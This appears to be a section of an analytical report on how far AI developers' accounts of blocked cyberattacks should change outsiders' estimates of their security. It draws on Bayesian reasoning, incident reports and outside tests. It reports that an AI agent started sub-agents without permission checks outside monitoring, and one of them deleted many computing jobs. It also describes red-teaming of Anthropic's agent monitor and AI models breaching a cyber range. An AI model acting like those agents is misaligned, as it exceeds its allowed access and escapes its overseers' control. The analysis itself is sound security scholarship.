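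## Calculating how much a blocked attack should change an estimate

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. To apply it to a report of a blocked attack, an outsider has to judge how probable the report would be if the developer had strong security, and how probable if it had weak security. Nobody seems to have measured either probability for an AI developer, so all the inputs below are illustrative. They can't show how secure OpenAI or Anthropic is, but they do show which facts about a report matter most.

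### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version that amounts to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the evidence looks impressive.

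Suppose a firm is either strong or weak at stopping phishing campaigns against its staff, and a campaign succeeds if the attackers take over an employee's account. A strong firm blocks 95% of campaigns and a weak firm blocks 60%. An outsider with no other information considers the two equally likely. An auditor then picks one campaign at random and finds that the firm blocked it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, so the odds that the firm is strong rise from 1:1 to 1.58:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 61%.

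The estimate rises by only 11 points because weak firms also block most attempts. If the auditor had picked a successful attempt, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, and the estimate would have fallen to 11%. With these inputs, one randomly picked success outweighs four randomly picked blocks.

People who start from different estimates can still agree on the ratio. After the same random block, an estimate of 10% should rise to 15%, and an estimate of 90% to 93%.

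### When the firm chooses which attack to publish

Developers don't usually let an auditor pick at random. Suppose the firm faced 20 attempts during the year and publishes one that it blocked. A reader learns only that the firm had at least one block to publish. The probability that a weak firm would let all 20 attempts through is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 91 million. Both kinds of firm therefore almost surely have a block to show, so the ratio is about 1 and the estimate stays at 50%. This is true even if the published attack is the same one the auditor would have picked.

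Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, makes the general point with a biased coin. The coin lands on heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with an even chance of each. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability of a bias toward heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

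| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bias toward heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips before looking at them | 8 | 89% |
| Looked for any three heads to report | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head, so the other seven were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

A developer that publishes a blocked attack is most like the speaker who looked for three heads, but its task is even easier because it needs only one blocked attack.

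Ignoring every report for this reason would be a mistake, and Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Selection weakens the evidence much less when someone other than the target picks the attack. Suppose a security company publicizes one campaign, and the target then decides whether to reveal how it ended. The target never admits that an attack succeeded, and it announces half of its blocks. A strong firm announces a block with a probability of 0.95 × 0.5, and a weak firm with a probability of 0.60 × 0.5. The 0.5s cancel, so the ratio is 1.58 again. The firm's freedom to stay silent doesn't weaken the evidence here, because the firm can't replace this campaign with a more flattering one.

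OpenAI's report on SweetSpecter falls between these cases. Proofpoint had already published the campaign, so OpenAI didn't pick it from a list only OpenAI could see. But Proofpoint hadn't named the target, and OpenAI could have written about another campaign or none. With the inputs above, the report should leave the estimate between 50% and 61%.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), an economics paper, models this kind of selection. A sender knows many true facts and can pass on only one. She wants the listener to be well informed, but also wants to push his decision in a particular direction. If she has many facts to choose from, she passes on one near the extreme, although she very probably also has one that would reveal the truth almost perfectly. A rational listener expects this and corrects for it, so she can't mislead him on average. He still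 ends up less well informed, because extreme cases are a less precise guide to the truth. This can make a well-informed expert less useful to him than someone who knows a single fact and shares his preferences.

As Haghtalab and colleagues note, Milgrom found in 1981 that a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of facts about a product picks the most favorable ones. If developers do the same, reporting an unimpressive block is slight evidence of weak defenses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an elite state group attacked the firm that year. A strong firm would have stopped the attack half the time and a weak firm 5% of the time, and either would have published that block instead of the block of an ordinary phishing email. The chance of having nothing better to report than the phishing email is then 90% for a strong firm and 99% for a weak one. The ratio is 0.91, so an estimate of 50%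 that the firm is strong falls to 48%. In practice, the effect is probably even smaller, since a firm may keep its best defenses secret.

If the sender in the model can commit to a rule in advance, she generally passes on the most representative fact instead, whatever her preferences. Similarly, a developer could announce in January that it will report the first serious phishing campaign of each quarter, however it ends. A block reported under that rule would be worth 1.58, the same as the auditor's.

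Outsiders learn more from additional published blocks only if they know how many attempts there were. A weak firm has about a 13% chance of blocking at least 15 of 20 attempts, whereas a strong firm is almost certain to, so the strong firm is about 8 times as likely to have 15 blocks to publish. But if the firm faced 2,000 attempts, even a weak one would have about 1,200 blocks to choose from, and publishing 15 would be no evidence of strong defenses. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that a reader who expects plenty of favorable evidence whether or not a claim is true needs a lot of it before changing an estimate much.

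### Adding the firm's silence about successful attacks

A developer that publishes a blocked attack usually doesn't mention any successful ones. That silence is evidence of good security only if the public would probably have heard about a successful attack. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none, which is evidence that no bear has visited recently. The inference fails if nobody looks, or if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, a developer may report no successful attacks because its monitoring is poor or because it hides its breaches.

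The disclosure probability, *d*, is the chance that someone detects a successful intrusion and the public then hears about it. For example, if a firm detects 40% of successful intrusions and 25% of those become public, *d* is 0.1.

Let *b* be the share of attempts that a firm blocks. Each attempt leads to a publicly known success with probability (1 − *b*)*d*, so the chance that the public hears of no success in 20 attempts is (1 − (1 − *b*)*d*)²⁰. The table applies this formula to the two kinds of firm.

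| *d* if strong | *d* if weak | Chance of silence if strong | Chance of silence if weak | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 0.004% | 9,800 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 1.2% | 52 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 60% | 67% | 0.9 | 47% |

If every successful attack becomes public, the absence of any reported success after 20 attempts is overwhelming evidence that a firm's defenses are strong. Only about one weak firm in 27,000 would get through 20 attempts without a success, compared with 36% of strong firms, so a strong firm is about 9,800 times as likely to have none to report. If only a tenth of successes become public, then with the same defenses, a strong firm is only about 2.0 times as likely as a weak one to have no reported successes.

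In the last row, a firm's silence is slight evidence that its defenses are weak. The weak firm suffers far more intrusions than the strong firm, but notices so few of them that it has less to disclose. The weak firm in this example lets through eight times as many attacks, so silence suggests weakness only if the strong firm is more than eight times as likely to disclose each intrusion. The table assumes it is ten times as likely, which is probably a larger gap than most real ones.

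Since nobody knows *d* for AI developers, the calculation should average each kind of firm's chance of silence over several values of *d*, then divide. If *d* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 for both kinds of firm, a strong firm stays silent 63% of the time and a weak one 22%, so the ratio is 2.9 and the estimate rises to 74%. Averaging the ratios for the two values, 9,800 and 2.0, would instead give about 4,900. That gives far too much weight to the optimistic value, *d* = 1, because if the firm is weak, its silence makes it very likely that *d* is low.

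The value of *d* also changes how readers should interpret a publicly known breach. Suppose the public learns of exactly one success in the 20 attempts. If *d* is 1, this favors strength by about 770 to 1, because a weak firm would almost certainly have had several successes. If *d* is 0.1, the same breach favors weakness by about 4 to 1, because there are probably others that the public hasn't heard about. Readers should therefore judge a single breach much less harshly when the developer reliably reports its failures. The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum is closer to the low-*d* case, since OpenAI had decided not to tell the public.

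### From ordinary phishing to a top state operation

A firm can block ordinary phishing very well and still be unable to protect its model weights from OC5, RAND's class for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Suppose that firms able to withstand an OC5 operation block 99% of ordinary phishing and that other firms block 95%. The rates are similar because either kind of firm can buy a good email filter. The likelihood ratio for blocking one randomly chosen phishing attempt is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. An outsider who gave a firm a 10% chance of withstanding an OC5 operation should therefore raise that estimate to 10.4% after learning of one such block.

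Twenty random blocked attacks, if independent, would raise the estimate from 10% to only 20%. The outsider would learn more from a single failure. A firm able to withstand a top state operation lets through 1% of ordinary phishing attacks, and a firm that isn't lets through 5%, so one random successful attack has a likelihood ratio of one fifth and would lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%.

Evidence about whether a firm could withstand a top state operation has to come from a test that firms able to do so would pass much more often than other firms. If they passed a demanding simulated attack 60% of the time and other firms passed it 5% of the time, one pass would have a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise the same 10% estimate to 57%.

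### What 20 failed attacks can rule out

Real firms don't come in just two kinds, so an outsider can instead ask which success rates a firm's record rules out. Suppose auditors examine 20 independent attempts of one kind and confirm that all failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The auditors can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that attempts of this kind succeed no more than about 14% of the time.

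By the same method, a single blocked attempt excludes only success rates above 95%. Auditors would need 59 attempts, all of them failures, to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They often use the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of patients to get a 95% upper limit on the side effect's rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For 20 attempts it gives 15%, which is close to the exact limit, but the exact formula is just as easy to use. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that researchers may want a different confidence level. At 99%, the limit for 20 attempts is about 21%.

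The limit is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, so the firm's actual rate may be lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators' use of the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If 20 attacks on a firm have all failed, the true success rate of such attacks may be 14% or close to zero.

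The calculation also assumes that the auditors noticed every successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answer and report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence. If the auditors of the 20 attacks would have noticed only half of any successful ones, the limit rises from 14% to 28%.

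An attacker who keeps trying may succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A developer's claim to block 99% of attacks could therefore be true even though this attacker would probably get in.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

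Most of these results assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If attackers send 20 copies of one email, as SweetSpecter did on a smaller scale, the copies provide no more evidence than one attempt. With *d* at 1, silence about them has a ratio of 1.58 instead of 9,800. If the attackers use four different methods five times each, the ratio is about 6.3.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A success rate of 1% may mean that each attempt has an independent 1% chance, or that one firm in a hundred has a gap that the method always gets through. An attacker who repeats the method 100 times against one firm has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case, but only a 1% chance in the second.

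But serious attackers change a failed method rather than repeat it 100 times. GTG-20006 changed its method when a security product recognized its malware. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point after each failure. That attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with about 10% for an attacker who doesn't learn.

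Adaptation by attackers also makes past blocks less useful for predicting future attacks. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that attackers may leave a weakness alone because they haven't found it or because another route is easier. If a developer improves its email filter, capable attackers may target its suppliers instead. The filter's record then looks better, even though part of the risk has only moved to the suppliers.

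### Herley's argument that nobody can disprove insecurity

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, raises a deeper objection to drawing conclusions from failed attacks. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because security includes avoiding bad outcomes in the future. The claim that a system is insecure is therefore unfalsifiable. Herley says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who thinks such passwords are insecure can always answer that the attack hasn't come yet.

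Nobody can refute a claim that a particular control is necessary either, because that would require finding a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley argues that lists of recommended controls therefore tend to grow, since a new attack can justify adding a control but no evidence can justify removing one. Comparing firms with and without the control may not show whether it is necessary. He gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Similarly, a developer's inner controls make no difference to its record as long as the email filter stops every attack.

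By Herley's argument, a critic who claims that a developer's defenses are too weak can maintain that claim whatever the developer publishes, even 500 blocked attacks. One successful attack would refute the developer's claim that its defenses are sufficient, but only if people recognize it, as Herley assumes they will. Outsiders probably won't notice if an intruder quietly copies research documents. When *d* is low, the developer's claim is therefore almost as hard to refute as the critic's.

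Herley's partial solution is to name a time interval or the conditions under which a weakness should make a visible difference. For example, a critic could claim that ten experienced professionals will reach the weights if they spend three months attacking the developer in 2027. If such a team tries and fails, the claim is false. The claim that "a sufficiently motivated attacker could steal the weights" can't be tested this way, because the critic can always say that the last attacker wasn't motivated enough.

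Another reply uses Bayes' rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evidence counts against a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is false than when it is true, even if it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The auditor's random block is compatible with the firm being weak, but it still raises the probability that the firm is strong from 50% to 61%. Herley considers probabilities very useful in practice because attackers have limited knowledge and can't change their methods freely.

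His objection still applies to the inputs. A critic who sees a block can decide afterwards that weak firms block 94% of attempts instead of 60%, which reduces the ratio from 1.58 to 1.01. A critic who starts by giving strong security a probability of zero will never raise that estimate, whatever the ratio. Readers can best guard against this by writing down their inputs before they see the report. They should also say what would lower their estimate, because a result can raise it only if the opposite result would lower it.

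Researchers don't agree on how scientific security claims can be. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper argued for scientific theories and Lakatos for mathematics. On that view, a developer's report of a successful attack can be more useful than another report of a failed one, because it shows where the developer's security claim was wrong.

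### What Abraham Wald could calculate from returning bombers

The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. The military had data on the damage to bombers that returned from missions, but none on the damage to those that were shot down. In the popular version of the story, officers wanted to armor the parts with the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to armor the engines instead, because planes with damaged engines hadn't come back.

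The evidence for that conversation is thin. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found that Wald's surviving memoranda are very technical and give the military no advice. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed the reasoning and wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who drew it around 2005 and used it in talks about web design.

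Wald's calculation is more useful here than the legend. In an example that Casselman works through, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits and 60 have one to five. Someone who looked only at the 60 damaged planes would find that all of them had survived their hits. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes. If we also assume that every hit is equally dangerous, his equation gives a plane about an 85% chance of surviving each hit, so about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down on the first hit.

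A blocked phishing email is like a bullet hole in a returning plane, since it shows where the defenses withstood a hit. But Wald knew that 400 planes had set out, so he knew exactly how many were missing, while people outside an AI developer don't know how many attacks there were or how many got through. According to Wallis, Wald also had good evidence that hits were spread evenly across the planes. Outsiders can't assume that attacks are spread evenly across a developer's defenses, because attackers look for weak points.

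Knowing the total number of attacks would help outsiders a great deal, even if some of the outcomes remained secret. For example, the firm in the earlier example might disclose that it had faced 20 independent phishing campaigns, with auditors confirming that it had blocked 17 and the outcomes of the other three kept secret. Even in the worst case for the firm, where all three succeeded, the likelihood ratio is still about 4.8 in favor of strong defenses, and the estimate rises from 50% to 83%.

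## Finding better evidence: detailed incident reports and outside tests

Outsiders could replace many of those invented inputs with real ones if developers described attacks more fully or if someone tested the defenses. Two incident reports from outside the AI industry illustrate how useful a fuller description can be.

### One phishing campaign against two companies

In the summer of 2022, the same phishing campaign hit two technology companies, and both published accounts of it. Cloudflare (2022), which protects and speeds up websites, explains in a blog post how it kept the attackers out. Twilio, whose software other businesses use to send texts and make calls, describes in its *Incident Report* (2022) how the attackers got in.

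On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received a text message within a single minute. It linked to a copy of the page where they log in through Okta, a login service. The copy sent any username and password entered there to the attackers, then asked for a one-time code, which many companies use as a second check. Such codes soon expire, so the attackers had built the page to pass on each entry immediately, giving them time to use the password and code on the real login page.

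Three Cloudflare employees gave away their passwords. The attackers tried to log in with them but failed, because Cloudflare also requires a hardware key, which every employee has, rather than a code. The key is a small device that proves its owner's identity only to the web address it is registered with, so a fake page can't collect a proof that works on the real one.

Twilio's current and former staff received hundreds of similar texts in mid-July. Twilio doesn't say how many entered their passwords, but some did, and the attackers used those passwords to open internal tools and read customer data. Twilio's count of affected customers rose from about 125 to 163 and finally to 209, out of more than 270,000. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio noticed the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorized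 activity on 9 August. It later gave every employee a hardware key, among other measures.

This is close to an experiment on one security control. The attackers were almost certainly the same, since Cloudflare learned from their server that they were also targeting Twilio. iTnews' *Twilio phishers went after Cloudflare, but failed* adds that both sets of fake addresses came from the same registrar. People at both companies fell for the phishing, so the attackers had working passwords for both. They got into Twilio but not Cloudflare, and the obvious difference is Cloudflare's hardware keys.

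The security keys weren't the only difference between Cloudflare and Twilio. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts within about a minute, the company warned everyone within ten minutes, and the hosting provider took the fake page down after 37. Twilio may also have faced a heavier attack. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes the group repeatedly targeting the same organization with several phishing sites within hours, whereas Cloudflare saw one wave. A company that buys a key for every employee probably also takes more care in other ways.

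These objections are less serious because the case for the keys doesn't rest on the comparison alone. Cloudflare's own logs are better evidence, because they recorded logins that had the correct password and failed only at the key. The company's speed can't explain those failures, because the attackers had tried the stolen passwords before Cloudflare finished resetting them, 48 minutes after the first text. Twilio's breach shows what these attackers did when a login worked.

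The numbers also show why an inner control was necessary. Three of the 76 employees, about 4%, were fooled. If each employee independently has a 4% chance of being fooled, a text to 76 people will fool at least one of them about 95% of the time. Training alone would have to be extraordinarily good to keep such an attacker out.

Even so, the result is evidence only about the control that the attackers encountered. In February 2024, Cloudflare disclosed that an intruder, probably working for a state, had entered its internal wiki and source code system the previous November. The intruder used an access token and the credentials of automated accounts, which had been stolen in a breach at Okta and which Cloudflare had failed to replace. No one is present to touch a hardware key when an automated account logs in. Readers in 2022 could rightly conclude that Cloudflare's logins were hard to phish,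 but it would have been too optimistic to conclude that the company was hard to enter.

### What an informative report states

Cloudflare's post is useful because it covers most of what an outsider would ask. A report on a thwarted attack should state:

1. How many attempts there were, in this campaign and in comparable ones over a fixed period. Without the second number, readers can't allow for selection.
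2. Who detected the attack, and when. A company that learned of it from a stranger may have been lucky.
3. Which control worked, in enough detail to tell what else it would stop.
4. Which controls failed.
5. How far the attacker got.
6. How the company ruled out a later or separate entry, including which logs and machines it searched.
7. Who checked these statements, and whether any of them worked outside the company.

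The table scores three reports on these points, giving 2 for a specific statement, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none.

| Item | Cloudflare, 2022 | OpenAI on SweetSpecter, 2024 | Anthropic on GTG-50020, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1: at least 76 staff, no count of other campaigns | 0: "a small number" of employees | 1: more than a dozen avenues |
| Detection | 2: employees, within about a minute | 1: an outside source, in May | 1: apparently Anthropic, from the actor's use of Claude |
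| Control that worked | 2: hardware keys | 0: unnamed "security controls" | 0: unnamed |
| Controls that failed | 2: domain monitoring and web filter | 0: none mentioned | 1: a vendor's sandbox, none of Anthropic's own |
| How far the attacker got | 2: valid passwords, failed logins | 1: clear only for corporate email | 1: not into Anthropic's "own systems" |
| Ruling out later entry | 2: log searches and device scans | 1: conversations with the targets | 0: no search described |
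| Who checked | 0: no outsider named | 1: Proofpoint described the attack but not its outcome | 0: no outsider named |
| Total out of 14 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The totals are crude, because the items aren't equally important and someone else might score several of them differently. But no reasonable scoring would close the gap, mainly because Cloudflare named both the control that worked and the ones that didn't.

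Cloudflare's post is surprisingly frank about what failed, given that the company sells security products. Cloudflare watches for new web addresses that contain its name, but the attackers had registered theirs less than 40 minutes before sending the texts, so it hadn't yet appeared among the new registrations. The company's web filter recognized the address as malicious only after some employees had clicked. Cloudflare also admits that it hadn't switched on for itself a control on newly registered addresses that it offered to customers. A post written purely as advertising would have left that out, so the admission makes the rest more believable.

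The fake page went on to offer a download of software for controlling the victim's computer. Cloudflare writes that its endpoint security would have stopped the installation. That may be true, but nobody reached that stage, so the attack provides no evidence for it. Even in a good report, readers have to separate what a company observed from what it expects.

The last item on the list matters most because it supports all the others, and Cloudflare scores zero on it. Twilio, which lost customer data, hired an outside forensics firm. This difference is probably typical, since a company that believes it stopped an attack has little reason to pay for an outside investigation, although outsiders have a greater need for one in that case.

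A second opinion also takes time, and a report that declares an attack over within days may be wrong even if it is honest. Twilio's count of affected customers grew by two thirds between 10 August and its final update on 27 October. In that update, the company also concluded that the same attackers had probably been behind a short break-in on 29 June, when an employee gave away a password over the phone. Twilio had told the affected customers in July, but someone who read only its first public account would have thought the attack began with the text messages.

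Companies choose which incidents to report, even when they report them in detail. Cloudflare published its report twenty days after the attack and one day after Twilio's disclosure had become news, when the comparison made Cloudflare look good. Readers can tell from the detail which control the attackers tested, but not how often that control fails in cases Cloudflare didn't publish. However, the company writes that it has seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys.

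### Whether the detail would help attackers

Developers can object that a report this detailed would help future attackers, and they are right about some of the details. If a company discloses which pattern its filter recognizes, attackers will avoid that pattern, and if it discloses that nobody reads its alerts on Sundays, they will attack then.

Most of the list is much less sensitive. The attackers already know how many messages they sent and where they got stuck, and they gain nothing from learning that an outside firm checked the logs. Disclosing the use of a hardware key doesn't help them much either, because the key works even when attackers know about it. The controls that failed and the method of detection are harder to disclose, but a company can often describe them safely once it has repaired the weakness.

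In 2025, the security company SentinelOne published a quite detailed account of attacks on itself. Besides the fake job applicants, it reported that hackers linked to China had probed its internet-facing servers and that an intruder had compromised a supplier that handled hardware for its employees. SentinelOne checked its own systems and found no sign of compromise. Although a security company is an attractive target, it evidently thought the benefits of publishing were worth the risk.

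Delaying publication is the simplest compromise. Cloudflare used its twenty days to block the attackers' servers and tighten its rules. AI developers have also published late, by about five months for SweetSpecter and four for the contractors who reached Mythos Preview. But neither company had committed to a date beforehand, and a company that can choose the delay after seeing how an incident turns out can also choose never to publish.

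Developers have relied more on redaction. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists ten controls that protect its weights, including a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Acknowledging that the caveats exist is more candid than listing ten controls without any, but readers can't tell whether the hidden problems are trivial. The list would be far more useful if the company published the caveats a year later, once it had fixed the problems.

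Companies can also share details in confidence. In 2022, Cloudflare contacted the other organizations it found on the attackers' server and passed on what it knew. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement provides a channel for this among AI developers. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee devote one of their five groups of recommendations to sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. This sharing can improve security without giving the public any evidence of the improvement. It could also provide that evidence if an independent party collected the reports and published totals.

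Aviation has had a system like that since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the accounts in a searchable database. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people aren't reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

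A blocked or contained attack is a kind of near miss, and an engineer who noticed that only one remaining control stood between an intruder and the model weights would be well placed to report it. AI developers have barely tried this kind of reporting. The nearest equivalents are the confidential near-miss data that the EU's code calls for and California's planned yearly summaries.

Aviation's incident reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. There are thousands of aircraft but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which developer an anonymous report described. NASA also warns that its reports are voluntary and can't be used to measure how common a problem is. A near-miss system for AI developers would therefore be useful for finding weaknesses that several of them share, but it wouldn't provide the missing count of attempted attacks.

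### Tests that don't wait for an attacker

Testers know how many attempts they made. They also know whether they got in, even if the company never noticed them, which removes the biggest source of uncertainty in reports about real attacks.

An outside test can be an audit, in which assessors compare a company's controls with a written list, or a red-team exercise, in which people attack the company with its permission. If half the staff were exempt from using login keys, an audit would reveal it, and a red team would find out whether an intruder could exploit the exemption. Companies also run bug-hunting programs, which reward outsiders for finding flaws.

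In September 2026, people in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Rao (2026) summarizes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Such programs are good at finding flaws, but they are a poor guide to a company's overall security because hunters report the flaws they find and nobody records their unsuccessful searches.

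Anthropic has allowed a more searching test of one of its defenses, the system that monitors how its own AI agents behave inside the company. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking it. They found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This evidence is valuable and, unlike a report of a blocked email, includes the defense's failures. But the test covered only the monitoring of AI agents, so it doesn't show whether a human intruder could have copied the weights.

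AI may soon make tests of whole networks much cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took administrative control of the network's research section in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

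At that price, a developer could have an AI attack a copy of its network repeatedly. The 59 failed attempts needed to put an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate would cost roughly $10,000 in model time. But the attempts would have to be independent, and one model may keep trying the same ideas, so a mixture of models and human testers would be better.

The institute's report is also a good example of how to publish a test, because it discloses three conditions that made the attack easier and that a reader of the headline alone would miss. The models faced automated protection, but no human defenders were watching the network. The institute had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber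 Security Centre adds that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. The test also didn't measure the defenses of OpenAI, whose models were the attackers.

### The reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct outside evidence on the two companies appeared in early December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both. According to EconoTimes's 4 December summary of the story, the reviews used RAND's standards and put both companies at or just below level three of five. EconoTimes also writes that the newspaper called their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and said misuse could be catastrophic.

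*FT "앤스로픽·오픈AI, 중국 등 국가 해킹에 취약"* (김, 2026), from the South Korean news service Newspim, repeats the warning about state hackers. It adds that in the same week the US government said Anthropic and OpenAI had both developed technology that could affect the security of some encryption now in use. If so, foreign intelligence services have a new reason to target the companies. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

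The score is hard to weigh without knowing how the reviewers reached it. EconoTimes doesn't name them or explain how their findings reached the newspaper. It says they examined "advanced systems" but not whether they tried to break in, inspected the controls or only read documents and interviewed staff. The score would deserve far more attention if they had managed to copy a set of dummy weights than if they had only filled in a questionnaire.

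EconoTimes also includes no reply from either company. Two statements that could be mistaken for replies come from an earlier Financial Times article about espionage. The companies made them in November, before the newspaper reported the reviews, and neither was responding to a rating. As Constantin reports, OpenAI said it treated the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", and Anthropic pointed to its strict vetting of staff, access controls and monitoring for insider risks.

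The alarming part of the story follows almost directly from the rating. Level three on RAND's scale is meant to protect against criminals and insiders, so any company at that level should expect to be vulnerable to leading state groups. The words "just below" are more surprising, because a company that falls short of level three may not reliably stop a well-organized criminal group. GTG-50020 was a criminal actor that wanted an unreleased model.

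The seriousness of a rating "just below" level three depends on what was missing. A company could have lacked a dozen minor controls from RAND's guide to that level or a single essential one. EconoTimes also doesn't specify whether the reviewers rated the protection of weights or of research secrets, so a company may have reached level three for one but not the other.

Other sources support the rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, describes the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to RAND's level three. Anthropic comes close to conceding this. Its protections still don't cover the most sophisticated state attackers, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer's protections currently do. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own weakness a few months before selling shares to the public.

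So outsiders can be fairly confident that neither company could count on keeping out a determined operation by a leading state. The exact level is less certain, because it comes from a brief summary of a newspaper report about reviews that may not have involved any attack. This evidence is still more informative than the SweetSpecter block, because the reviewers were judging the companies against the whole range of attacks. The rating doesn't show whether any state has already broken in.

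### What tests miss, and which results become public

A test is usually much smaller than the attack it stands in for. METR's exercise involved one person for three weeks, whereas an OC4 operation can occupy 100 specialists for a year. No developer is likely to pay for a realistic test on that scale every year. Testers can shorten the work by assuming the attacker's first step has succeeded, for example by being given an employee's laptop and password. They then learn about the inner controls, but they have to guess how hard the first step would have been.

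Testers also obey rules that attackers ignore. They can't bribe an engineer or threaten her family, and they can't break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part. The limit on suppliers is especially important for AI developers. GTG-50020 stole its API keys from a vendor, and the people who reached Mythos Preview went through contractors. Anthropic could have scored very well in the same month on a test limited to its own network.

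A test can cover only the systems its designers have thought of. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to the report, Anthropic found out because of the damage. Even a thorough test of the monitoring system would have missed these agents, because they were never connected to it.

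Test results also go out of date, and they do so sooner at a fast-growing company. Anthropic expects to become harder to defend as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A clean result from the spring may be little evidence that a data center opened in the autumn is secure.

Which test results become public also depends on who releases them. A developer can publish the tests it passes and keep a failure private by calling the test an internal exercise. Leaks have the opposite bias, because a newspaper is more likely to run a story about labs that are vulnerable to Chinese hackers than one about a lab that did better than expected. The December reviews may therefore not be typical of the outside assessments these companies have had. Readers can't simply average the successes that companies publish and the failures that the press reports.

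A developer could remove much of this doubt by announcing the testers, the scope and the publication date before the test begins. It would then have to publish a bad result or visibly break its word. It could still hold back technical details for a while, provided the testers wrote the public summary and could object if the company's own account was misleading.

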